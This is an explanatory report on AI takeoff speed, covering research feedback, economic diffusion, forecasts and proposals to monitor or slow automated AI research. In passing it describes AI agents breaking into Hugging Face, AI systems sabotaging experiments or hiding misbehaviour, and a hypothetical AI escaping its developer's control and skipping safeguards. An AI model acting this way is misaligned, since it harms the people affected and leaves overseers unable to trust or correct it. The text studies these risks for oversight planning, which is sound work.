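2. **Ability gained from better software.** Across models, each doubling of training compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a doubling of algorithmic efficiency is worth the same. In their formula this is an elasticity of 6.5, because the score rises by 6.5 points when compute grows by a factor of *e*, or about 2.7.
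3. **Research effort gained from greater ability.** This is how much each extra ECI point adds to the laboratory's total research effort. They call it ε.

The condition is 1 × 6.5 × ε > 1, so ε must be above about 0.15. With a return of 1, research effort has to double each time algorithmic efficiency doubles. Each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points, so each point has to increase research effort by roughly 15%. For Anthropic to meet the condition, switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 would have had to make its research about 15% more productive.

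Cunningham and colleagues had almost no direct evidence on ε, so they used the staff poll. In early 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. If the later claim of a fourfold gain is correct, and it came with a rise of 16 ECI points, each point added about 9% (1.09^16 ≈ 4). Meeting the threshold would have required about a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. At 9%, AI still speeds up research, but progress would gradually slow if the laboratory stopped adding people and chips.

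The estimate of 9% per ECI point is probably too high. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold claim is very likely an overestimate. It also describes only what staff produce, and research needs compute too. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, as in one of the estimates of *r*, making staff four times as productive raises total effort only 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point. Anthropic judged in August that research was not yet twice as fast, which would give less than 4.5% per point over the same 16 points. The poll was also about Mythos Preview, whereas the 16-point rise is to Opus 4.8.

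The 15% threshold is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how quickly algorithmic efficiency has grown, and the threshold varies considerably depending on which one is used. The table assumes that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | What the estimate covers | Returns to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|---|
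| 2.5-fold | Main stage of training, at frontier scale | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold (the estimate they used) | Main stage of training | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | All stages of development | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | All stages of development | 2.1 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, the claimed 9% would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but 3% and 4.5% would not. However, research inputs may now be growing faster than threefold a year, which would reduce the returns and raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

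The assumption that better algorithms are worth as much as more compute is also doubtful, since many software improvements work best at large scale. ECI scores can also mislead if a laboratory calculates them itself. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview, suggests that Anthropic may optimise its models more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate its own ECI figures relative to Epoch AI's. It mentions that the technology writer Ramez Naam converted the model's score to the public scale and got a less impressive result, but it does not verify his conversion.

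In a note for METR, two of the economists who made the calculation call it "very loose" and a first draft, and say they cannot rule out a substantial acceleration. Chan and colleagues also think productivity gains are still below the threshold, but that newer systems are probably approaching it.

The main reason to expect stronger feedback is that the 9% is an average over a period that began when coding agents barely helped. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, because those two early models were of little use to researchers. Within the 16 points, the later ones may likewise have raised productivity more than the earlier ones. If the first eight points raised it by only 25% and the next eight supplied the rest of the fourfold gain, the recent rate would be about 15% per point, which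 is roughly the threshold.

OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that its researchers now find agents much more valuable, but it does not show how much more research they get done. To find out, a laboratory could randomly assign researchers to an older or a newer model and compare their results. It would also need to publish how it divides its research spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on how much is spent on running AI.

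## If AI abilities jumped, would the economy change as fast?

Suppose the feedback became strong enough for one laboratory's AI to improve as much in a year as it otherwise would in ten. The new system would still have to work in hospitals, factories and courts, which usually take years to change. Economists disagree widely about what would follow. *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) contrasts the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to raise American GDP by less than 2% over ten years, with forecasters who think world output could plausibly grow by more than 30% a year. At 30%, output doubles in about 2.6 years.

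Some of this gap comes from different assumptions about AI's abilities. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, objects that one widely cited estimate, of about 1% over a decade, essentially holds those abilities at their 2023 level. The estimate may be right for the AI of 2023, but it is of little use for predicting what would happen after a jump.

### Narrow and broad abilities

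An AI could become far better at AI research without becoming much more useful to anyone else. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish narrow abilities, which help find better algorithms, from broad abilities, which raise economic output. Only narrow abilities feed back into AI research, so they can accelerate by themselves.

Whether broad abilities accelerate too depends on how much each gain in algorithmic efficiency adds to them. Suppose efficiency doubles in 8 months, then in 4, then 2, then 1. If every doubling raised broad abilities by 8%, they would accelerate too. But if the doublings raised them by 8%, 4%, 2% and 1%, broad abilities would improve by about 1% a month throughout, and customers would see steady progress even during a self-sustaining acceleration inside the laboratory.

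According to Cunningham and colleagues, broad abilities accelerate only if two terms add up to more than 1. The first is the percentage by which the speed of algorithmic progress rises when efficiency rises by 1%. The second, which they call a superelasticity, is the percentage change in how strongly efficiency affects broad abilities for the same 1% rise. In the example, the first is 2 and the second is −1, so the total is 1 and the pace stays constant.

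The second term could well be negative. Computers already beat people at many well-defined optimisation problems, so more compute and better algorithms might be enough for them to surpass people at improving algorithms. Running a hospital ward or a sales team, by contrast, may depend on data that nobody has collected.

A narrow acceleration would probably extend beyond AI research. Cunningham and colleagues expect it in work that a computer can check, such as software, games and mathematics. AI might solve long-standing mathematical puzzles and make breakthroughs in computational chemistry that lead to new materials, while messier fields advance slowly. AI in 2026 already looks somewhat like this. Binder notes that it has begun to produce original proofs on long-standing open problems, but he compares watching Claude run a small shop to watching a child run a lemonade stand.

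Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of ability are not fully separate. Software is a large industry as well as a research tool, so a narrow acceleration would have some economic effect. A narrow system might also discover a way for AI to learn from very few examples and update its weights while it works. Such an AI could learn a hospital's routines on the job, and narrow progress would then quickly become broad.

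Charles Jones's review article *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) considers what would follow if machines could do every task more cheaply than people. Cunningham and colleagues note that the article largely sets aside the distinction between narrow and broad jumps in ability. Arguments about an AI that can do everything apply to a broad jump. After a narrow jump, most adoption lags would remain, because the AI would be no better than before at the work that firms struggle to hand over.

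### Could AI handle its own adoption?

The case for fast economic change depends on a broad jump in AI abilities. An AI that could do any cognitive job could also do most of the work of adoption, such as connecting old systems and retraining staff, because that work is cognitive.

Today, an insurer with claims records in three incompatible databases might spend two years and a large consulting budget joining them before it could automate anything. A sufficiently capable AI could read the old code, write the connections, test them on past claims, ask the clerks about unwritten exceptions, and coach each employee separately. A laboratory could also give every customer a copy of this AI at once, which nobody could do with the architects of the first electric factories.

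Binder expects AI of this kind to spread more like skilled workers arriving in an economy than like cars or trains. An employer doesn't have to rebuild the office around a new accountant, who learns the firm's software and asks when something is unclear. The comparison is persuasive for remote work but weaker where an employer has to prove that the work is safe, since a newly arrived surgeon also has to wait for a licence.

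New firms could avoid some of the remaining delay. An established company has staff, contracts and equipment suited to its old methods, while a bookkeeping firm founded around AI has nothing to convert. If it charged a tenth of the usual price, its rivals would have to copy it or lose their clients. The delay would then depend mostly on how quickly customers switched. It might be months in bookkeeping and much longer in banking or medicine, where a new firm needs approval before it can serve anyone.

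### The industrial explosion

Software and advice can spread quickly, but much of the economy consists of making, moving and building things. In *The industrial explosion*, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson describe three stages by which AI could speed up this work. They think AI could first raise physical output about tenfold within a few years by directing human workers. Robots would then replace the workers, and robot-run factories would build more robots and factories, doubling their number about once a year. Finally, nanotechnology (molecular-scale machinery) could copy itself in days or weeks.

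Some readers thought these estimates were too low. One questioned treating biological reproduction as an upper limit on speed, because evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. Another argued that if the best workers are many times better than the average, AI direction could help the rest by more than Hadshar and Davidson assume. The last stage remains very speculative, however, because the evidence that fast replication is possible comes only from living things.

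The yearly doubling has better support. Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), calculated it separately using the American government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others, such as the aluminium that goes into aircraft. Companion tables list each industry's buildings and equipment. Binder applied a method devised by the mathematician John von Neumann to these figures to find the fastest rate at which the whole system could expand if it made its own workers.

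| Binder's assumptions | Time for physical output to double |
|---|---|
| Full automation with American production methods of 2017 | about 1 year |
| The same, including construction delays | well under 2 years |
| Half of output reinvested | 20 months |
| No fossil fuels, at today's costs | closer to 2 years than 1 |
| First doubling, starting from today's economy | several years |

An automated economy grows much faster than today's because it can reinvest far more. At present people consume about four fifths of what the economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building many more factories would be pointless without anyone to staff them. If robots could staff them, each new factory could help build more factories.

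Robots could be cheap enough to pay for themselves quickly. Binder's example is a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a person who costs $30 an hour. It pays for itself after 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. If it worked at half a person's speed and stood idle half the time, it would take 24 weeks. These figures leave out electricity, repairs and the cost of running the AI. Binder argues that robots have had good enough hardware for decades but lacked a competent controller, pointing out that people have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s.

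The last row of the table matters most for the speed of impact. An economy that makes consumer goods cannot immediately make robots, and the machine tools needed to build robots are scarce. In Binder's model of the transition, electricity generation doubles in about four years and then again in another two, while robot production rises from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. At first, the prices of physical goods go up as investors compete for machinery and builders, and more people might work in factories.

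If world output followed the same path as electricity, this industrial explosion would count as a slow takeoff on Christiano's test, because a four-year doubling would finish well before any one-year doubling. Binder also assumes that AI can already do all human cognitive work at a competitive cost, and he says current systems are not close to that. On the other hand, he assumes no new technology, but AI would probably invent better robots and production methods.

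Binder treats diffusion as a delay of a few years at worst, which he calls a rounding error next to the uncertainty over whether such AI arrives in 2030 or 2050. That is fair for predicting when the economy would be transformed. But a few years is much longer than a hard takeoff, so his argument does not show that the economy would change as fast as AI abilities.

### Two feedback loops in the wider economy

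Binder's calculation leaves out research. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) includes it by modeling the economy as an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. The model has two feedback loops.

The technological loop runs between fields of research. Better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. Some of these researchers design better chips, which can run even more researchers, some of whom improve the software again. Ideas may get harder to find within each field, but progress in other fields partly makes up for this.

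In the economic loop, AI raises output and firms invest part of the extra income in chips, machinery and research, which raises output further. If the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, growth becomes explosive, meaning the growth rate itself keeps rising.

In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, where output becomes infinite. No real economy could produce infinite output, but growth would be extraordinary well before the model broke down.

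In a column, *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, the same four economists estimate that automating 13% of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth, and automating 8% would double the steady growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research contributes about ten times as much towards explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have historically diminished much less.

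These thresholds are low partly because, in the model, more of one task can always make up for a shortage of another. Suppose AI takes over 13% of equally important tasks and does more and more of each, while people do the other 87% as before. The table compares the model's assumption (an elasticity of substitution of 1) with a case where the tasks are complements (an elasticity of 0.5).

| Increase in AI's work on its 13% of tasks | Total output if tasks substitute as the model assumes | Total output if tasks are complements |
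|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.35 times | 1.13 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.5 times | 1.15 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 6.0 times | 1.15 times |

With complements, output can never rise by more than 15%, however many AI workers there are. Davidson and colleagues call this fading effect "endogenous dampening" and agree that such bottlenecks are important in the economics of AI. They cite a 2026 paper by Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, whose subtitle refers to weak links that "tame the growth explosion".

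They reply that AI can keep taking over new tasks. In the example with complements, output could rise at most twofold if AI did half the tasks and tenfold if it did 90%. Davidson and colleagues show that fast enough automation can outweigh the dampening. The dispute is therefore about how quickly AI would learn the remaining tasks and firms would hand them over.

The six-year result does not settle whether the economy would change as fast as AI abilities. Davidson and colleagues describe it as a back-of-the-envelope calibration that leaves out bottlenecks. They add that explosive growth could still take many decades to reach the singularity if the feedback is only just past the threshold. They also assume that the 5% automation has already happened, so any years firms need to reach it come on top of the six.

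### What would still take time?

Much of the delay after a jump would come from the physical world. Chan and colleagues, who take an intelligence explosion seriously, acknowledge that even AI that surpassed people at everything might not greatly speed up technological progress, because it would still need time to run scientific experiments, create supply chains for specialised materials and comply with regulation.

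Better planning could shorten some experiments and eliminate others. An AI might simulate a thousand drugs and select only the best one for testing in patients. But to learn whether the drug prevents relapses over five years, doctors would have to wait five years or accept a less direct measure. Construction has more room to speed up, since robots could work at night and engineers could prefabricate more of a building. A chip factory would still need machines from suppliers, who would first have to expand their own factories.

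A jump in AI ability might also provoke political responses that could slow economic change further. Binder reports that the United States temporarily put export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 within days of its release because of the hacking abilities of such models. Local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from *The Economist* that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Projects worth $85 billion have fallen through in three years. Cunningham and colleagues also think faster change may hurt workers more, and compare it to the "China Shock", the surge of Chinese imports that hurt many American manufacturing towns. Workers are likely to resist harder if they lose their jobs in a year than if their occupation shrinks over a generation.

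Binder replies that a ban would have to hold everywhere. If one American state kept the robots out, a neighbouring state would collect the profits. A country with a two-year lead in an economy that doubled every year would have four times its rival's production. Such competition makes a permanent worldwide halt unlikely. The argument is less convincing about timing, because a government that welcomed robot factories would still have to find the land, power and machine tools to build them.

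People may also want other people to do certain jobs, whatever machines can do. Binder gives babysitting and singing as examples and argues that they would not stop physical production from doubling. He is right about production, but such services could still slow GDP growth. As manufactured goods became cheaper, childcare and live music would take up a larger share of spending, so their slow growth would hold down GDP growth more. Binder measures physical output partly because an industrial explosion would upend the prices on which GDP depends. Steel production might double every year while GDP rose much more slowly, in which case Binder and Jones could both be right about different quantities.

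### Which delays could a more capable AI shorten?

The causes of delay differ in how far intelligence can reduce them, and in whether they would restrain an AI that ignored the rules.

| Cause of delay | Could a more capable AI shorten it? | Does it bind an AI that does not wait for permission? |
|---|---|---|
| Connecting old systems, training staff, redesigning work | Yes, greatly | Partly, if it needs the organisation's cooperation |
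| Established firms that are slow to change | Yes, by founding competitors | Hardly |
| Proving that a system is reliable | Partly, with better tests | No |
| Experiments on living things | Partly, with fewer and better experiments | Yes, though it could skip safeguards |
| Building factories, power plants and chips | Partly, more so once robots are common | Yes |
| Licences, planning rules and liability | Only by helping people with the paperwork | No |
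| Customers who prefer a human being | Little | No, if it doesn't need customers |

The right-hand column matters because harmful uses often skip the steps that slow down useful ones. Chan and colleagues compare viruses with vaccines. AI could speed up the design of both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each person. Hacking depends even less on physical steps.

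Planning law would not delay an AI that had escaped its developer's control, but the AI would still need chips and electricity, and at first it would have to get them from an economy that people ran. Physical limits are therefore more dependable than legal ones. They would slow theft and sabotage less than building anything new, because theft and sabotage use equipment that already exists.

### Fast in the laboratory, slower outside

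It is therefore quite possible for AI capabilities to have a hard takeoff while their impact grows gradually. Suppose software progress followed Chan and colleagues' calculation and reached ten times its original pace after about 17 months. If the resulting AI could do all cognitive work, and industry then expanded as in Binder's model, physical output would take several more years to double for the first time. The AI would far exceed human ability before most people saw any of this industrial growth.

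In a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposes measuring takeoff by physical technology for a similar reason. She asks how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials and robotics would make in each calendar year after AI automated their intellectual work. On the classic fast view, these fields improve little while AI improves itself over a few months. The resulting AI then takes months, weeks or even days to produce technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the self-improvement loop requires robots to automate AI's whole production chain, including its hardware, so physical technology speeds up earlier and more gradually but still transforms the world within years. Cotra suspects that many people who worry little about AI expect neither scenario, and think automated science would make research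 only modestly faster or just keep it from stagnating.

The classic hard-takeoff view depends on an AI that can get around slow experiments and supply chains almost entirely by thinking. Nobody has shown that this is possible for most technologies. But AI could make much better use of existing equipment, so the first months would still bring changes. Software, mathematics and computer security could change within months, and remote office work soon afterwards where employers allowed it. Manufacturing and energy would take years because somebody has to build the plants. Medicine, schools and courts might take longer still, because evidence arrives slowly, changes need formal approval, and people prefer human judgement.

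Even on the slower course, with output doubling in four years, the economy would grow 19% a year, about twice China's average over its three decades of fastest growth. Companies and governments with access to the best AI could also gain a lot of power before output rose. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small gaps in technical skill between developers could become large gaps in what they can do, and Chan and colleagues think a state might turn a modest lead into a decisive one in cyberspace, where it would not have to build anything first.

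## What do forecasters expect, and how much time would people have to respond?

Forecasts about takeoff often seem to contradict each other because they are about different events. A laboratory might automate its programming years before AI could run a hospital, and it might automate all its research without speeding up progress much.

### The AI 2027 scenario and its record

In April 2025 a small forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, published a scenario called AI 2027. In it, a fictional company, OpenBrain, goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) during 2027. This was faster than its authors expected. When the scenario was published, Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could do virtually everything as well as top people was 2028, while Eli Lifland's and Thomas Larsen's were 2031. These dates come from *Common Ground between AI 2027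 & AI as Normal Technology*, an essay the three later wrote with Kapoor and Narayanan for Asterisk.

They were also very uncertain. In AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one of Lifland's models gave a median of 2027 for a superhuman coder, with an 80% interval from 2025 to 2039. A month later, an updated version gave a median of 2029, with an interval from 2026 to 2052. Almost nothing that happens this decade could contradict a forecast that wide, so the scenario's specific predictions for 2025 are a better test.

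In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions and concluded that progress on measurable quantities had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The group had expected a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The group had imagined the leading company three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but now judged the top American companies to be within two months of one another.

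The AI Futures Project got the 65% figure by averaging by category, because 7 of the 15 predictions were about compute. Giving every prediction equal weight yields 75%. In a later update, the group put the pace at 70 to 90%. It also listed some predictions that had not come true. China's government had not merged the country's AI projects, as far as the group knew, and Anthropic and OpenAI were less secure than OpenBrain was supposed to be by mid-2026.

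This is a respectable record for such a detailed forecast, but it provides little evidence about takeoff. Every prediction graded so far concerns the period before AI automates its own research, and the scenario's most disputed claim is about what happens afterwards.

### How the authors' dates have moved

The authors have since moved their dates both earlier and later. In December 2025 they moved their median date for full coding automation later by three to five years. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) attributes most of that change to a better model of AI R&D automation, and less to new evidence.

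About three months later, they moved their dates earlier again in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). The update forecasts when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering, a milestone it calls an "automated coder". Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because METR's time horizons were growing faster than they had thought. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

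A simple calculation in the later update shows how much such judgements matter. Kokotajlo estimates that AI now makes programmers at AI companies twice as fast, and that the gain (the speed-up minus 1) doubles every five months. He thinks an automated coder would correspond to a 20-fold speed-up, so the gain has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes slightly more than four doublings, or about 21 months. If the present speed-up is instead 1.04, which he treats as roughly the lowest plausible value, the gain needs nearly nine doublings, or about 44 months.

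The group also tried extrapolating from time horizons and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. Kokotajlo finds this encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same people guessed the inputs to all three methods and concede that they may have subconsciously favoured their existing views.

In early 2026, Kokotajlo expected about one year between full coding automation and superintelligence, and Lifland expected about two. These forecasts are near the border between a hard and a gradual takeoff. The group has since updated its model to include the time that training runs take, which made the predicted takeoff somewhat slower.

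### Other forecasts that can be checked

In August 2025, METR (2025) published a pilot survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts in AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records at predicting other kinds of events, estimated the chance that AI progress would become three times as fast. This meant that "effective compute" would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Effective compute combines the compute used in training with the efficiency of the algorithms, so doubling both counts as a fourfold gain.

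The median answer was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. The two years must end before 2029, so they have to begin by the end of 2026, although most of the speed-up could come later in the period.

The participants also gave forecasts assuming that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median probability of a threefold acceleration rose to 18%, but the experts' barely changed, at 20.5%.

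The experts and superforecasters disagreed far more about the effects on society. The survey covered four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of world energy use within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The two groups still disagreed when they assumed that AI progress had become three or ten times as fast. The experts generally took this to mean that AI could do everything people can, while the superforecasters expected physical barriers and human intervention to limit the damage. Much of their dispute was therefore about impact takeoff. METR calls the results only suggestive because the sample was tiny.

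In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gives about a 60% chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, and 30% for 2027. If this has not happened by the end of 2028, he thinks the present approach to AI has a fundamental deficiency that people will have to fix. However, his forecast could come true without a hard takeoff, because a successor built without people might be only slightly better than its predecessor.

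The Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel gave much later dates for a much more demanding event. The panellists forecast when most of them would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the experts' median was 2050 if it happens at all, with a 25% chance by 2039. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

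| Event | Forecasters | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| An AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI | Kokotajlo; Lifland | Median mid-2028; mid-2030 |
| A frontier model can train its successor without people | Clark | 30% for 2027, about 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Two years of AI progress at three times the earlier pace, before 2029 | METR's experts; superforecasters | 20%; 8% |
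| AI completes eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time | Forecasting Research Institute's experts; superforecasters | Median 2030; 2028 |
| AGI, if it ever arrives | Forecasting Research Institute's experts; superforecasters | Median 2050; 2047 |

These forecasts could all be roughly right. AI might automate its own research in 2028, improve faster mainly in software and mathematics, and still take two more decades to outperform good professionals in every office job.

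### Where the two camps agree

Kapoor and Narayanan expect AI to change the economy over decades, while AI 2027 forecasts that it will transform the world within a decade. But when some of the people behind these forecasts met at a workshop in July 2025 to look for strongly held disagreements about the near future, they found none.

According to Asterisk, both sides think AI will behave like a normal technology until "strong AGI" exists, meaning AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as top people. Until then, they expect that automating one part of AI research will leave another part as the bottleneck, so progress will speed up but not dramatically. They all thought AI might beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but none would be very surprised if it still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029. They agree that strong AGI would not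 be a normal technology if companies built and deployed it within a decade.

Forecasters disagree about whether a laboratory could build a self-rewriting AI by itself. Kapoor and Narayanan think doing so would require feedback from the real world, while AI 2027 predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI fully automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong about AI as a whole if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

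This makes the dispute hard to settle in advance. Both sides expect slow adoption, high benchmark scores and embarrassing failures for the next few years. They disagree about whether research will speed up sharply as AI takes over the last tasks that people still do in it, and once that becomes clear, there might be little time left to respond.

### What would a gradual takeoff allow?

A gradual takeoff would let people learn from the failures of weaker systems. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators could study the failure while people were still doing much of the work on the next model. Clark gives a hypothetical example of what could happen without such corrections. If a technique for keeping AI to its intended goals were 99.9% accurate, and the errors compounded with each generation, accuracy would fall to about 95% after 50 generations and 61% after 500. The number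 of generations between human checks matters as well as the number of months.

Governments also need time to respond. Suppose a government takes 18 months after an accident to investigate, write a rule and bring it into force. At today's pace, AI software doubles in efficiency four times in that period, so the rule applies to software 16 times as efficient as the software that caused the accident. In Chan and colleagues' calculation of an intelligence explosion, efficiency doubles almost 11 times in 18 months, making the software about 1,900 times as efficient. The rule might well address a problem that no longer matters and miss several new ones.

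Rivals would also find it harder to catch up. The AI Futures Project estimates that Chinese developers are about seven months behind the leading American models. At today's pace of software progress, efficiency roughly triples in seven months. If progress were ten times as fast for everyone and the lag were still seven months, the efficiency gap would be nearly 50,000-fold. Leaks and imitation could shorten the lag, but a rival would have to cut it to about three weeks to keep the gap at its present size.

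Workers could have more time to retrain, because most lose their jobs only when employers adopt AI. A hard takeoff in capabilities with ordinary adoption lags could give an accountant several years to find other work, but a bank only weeks to defend itself against a much better hacker. People who write software for a living would get less warning than most.

Rapid progress might also help people respond. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) point out that it could spur politicians to act, and that AI could improve forecasting. But they warn that time pressure could produce hasty restrictions that are too broad or impossible to enforce. Legislators would also still have to agree on a law, even if AI drafted it in minutes.

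### Which early signs would show a takeoff beginning?

Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated AI R&D and whether people can still oversee it. They are especially concerned about the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. The table lists some of the most useful measures and how reluctant the researchers think companies might be to share each.

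| Sign | What it would suggest | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| A given level of ability needs much less compute each year | AI progress is speeding up | Low to moderate |
| Researchers spend less time doing experiments and more time directing and checking AI | AI is doing more of the research | Low to moderate |
| Fewer researchers produce the same amount of work | AI is replacing researchers, and fewer people can check it | Moderate to high |
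| More AI-written code and analysis turns out to have defects | Checking is falling behind | Moderate to high |
| AI systems sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour more often | The work needs closer oversight | Moderate to high |
| AI has more influence on decisions such as whether to start a large training run | Mistakes by AI would matter more | High |

If AI is replacing research labour, compute should also take up a growing share of research spending, and companies should use more of that compute to run their own models. The 100-fold rise in OpenAI's internal use of coding models is a change of this kind.

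No single measure is enough. Better algorithms can reduce the compute needed for a given ability, but some of them work only because the company has also bought more chips. Staff numbers could rise shortly before full automation, because the remaining human tasks become more valuable as AI takes over the others. Combining measures is more informative. For example, if AI were making more of the important decisions while its work contained more undetected errors, a company would have good reason to slow down, regardless of benchmark scores.

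Outsiders can see benchmark scores and released products, but most of these signs are in staff records, accounts and code reviews. Laboratories also use new systems internally before releasing them, so their research may change months before their products do. Publishing the data could reveal a company's strategy to competitors, and a report that its AI had sabotaged experiments could frighten customers. Companies have less reason to hide good results, so what they disclose voluntarily is likely to make them look good.

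Researchers outside the companies can estimate some figures, such as how many people a company employs (from LinkedIn) and roughly how it divides its compute. Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest that companies report the more sensitive measures to governments confidentially, perhaps combined into totals for the whole industry.

Someone also has to decide what reading is too high. Anthropic and OpenAI publish several measures of this kind, but neither has proposed a level that would trigger limits, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026). Without such a level, a company could watch every indicator rise and have no commitment to act.

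### Could people slow a takeoff deliberately?

Adoption lags occur without anyone imposing them, but they do little to slow research inside a laboratory. Companies or governments could slow that research directly by choosing to limit it. Chan and colleagues argue that governments must prepare such limits in advance, because progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking.

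Chan and colleagues first propose that companies report to governments and outside auditors on how much of their research AI does, how fast their algorithms are improving, what is holding progress back and how staff oversee the work. Independent evaluators might also have to test a system before a company used it internally, or auditors might work inside the company, much as the American nuclear regulator stations inspectors at power plants. They would reserve the strictest requirements for the companies whose AI is best at AI R&D.

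They also suggest ways to control the pace:

- Companies might have to show that they had adequate safety measures before continuing to develop or use a system.
- Rules might limit how much AI abilities could increase within a given period.
- Governments and data centre operators might prepare to pause particular AI research jobs in an emergency.
- Companies might have to run some automated research on computers cut off from outside networks.

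Chan and colleagues calculate that a rule holding software to today's pace would stretch the first nine doublings from about 17 months to just over 40. That would give people almost two more years in total to study each generation and pass laws. But a regulator would need a reliable measure of software quality, and researchers do not agree on one. The regulator would also depend on data from the company whose progress it was trying to limit.

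Slowing AI has drawbacks. Patients might wait longer for treatments that AI could have helped discover. Chan and colleagues warn that a government could abuse the power to slow research, for example by restricting every company except its favourite. Companies and countries that slowed down would worry about rivals that did not. To agree on a slowdown, they would need ways to check that nobody was secretly running automated research, and Chan and colleagues say these tools still need preparation. A country that feared its rival was about to gain a decisive lead might threaten or take pre-emptive action.

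How burdensome a limit would be depends on its kind. If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that outside bottlenecks will prevent an explosion, a rule that applies only when progress exceeds today's pace would rarely restrict anyone. A general halt would delay useful products whether or not they are right. Reporting is less burdensome still and has the broadest support. Kapoor, Narayanan and the AI 2027 team all favour transparency, independent audits and stronger protection for whistleblowers, and they agree that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous. None of the 11 points in their joint essay is a proposal to slow AI down.

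The AI Futures Project's forecast dates now assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. If governments or companies deliberately slow it down, an automated coder arriving in 2032 would not by itself show that a forecast of 2028 was wrong.
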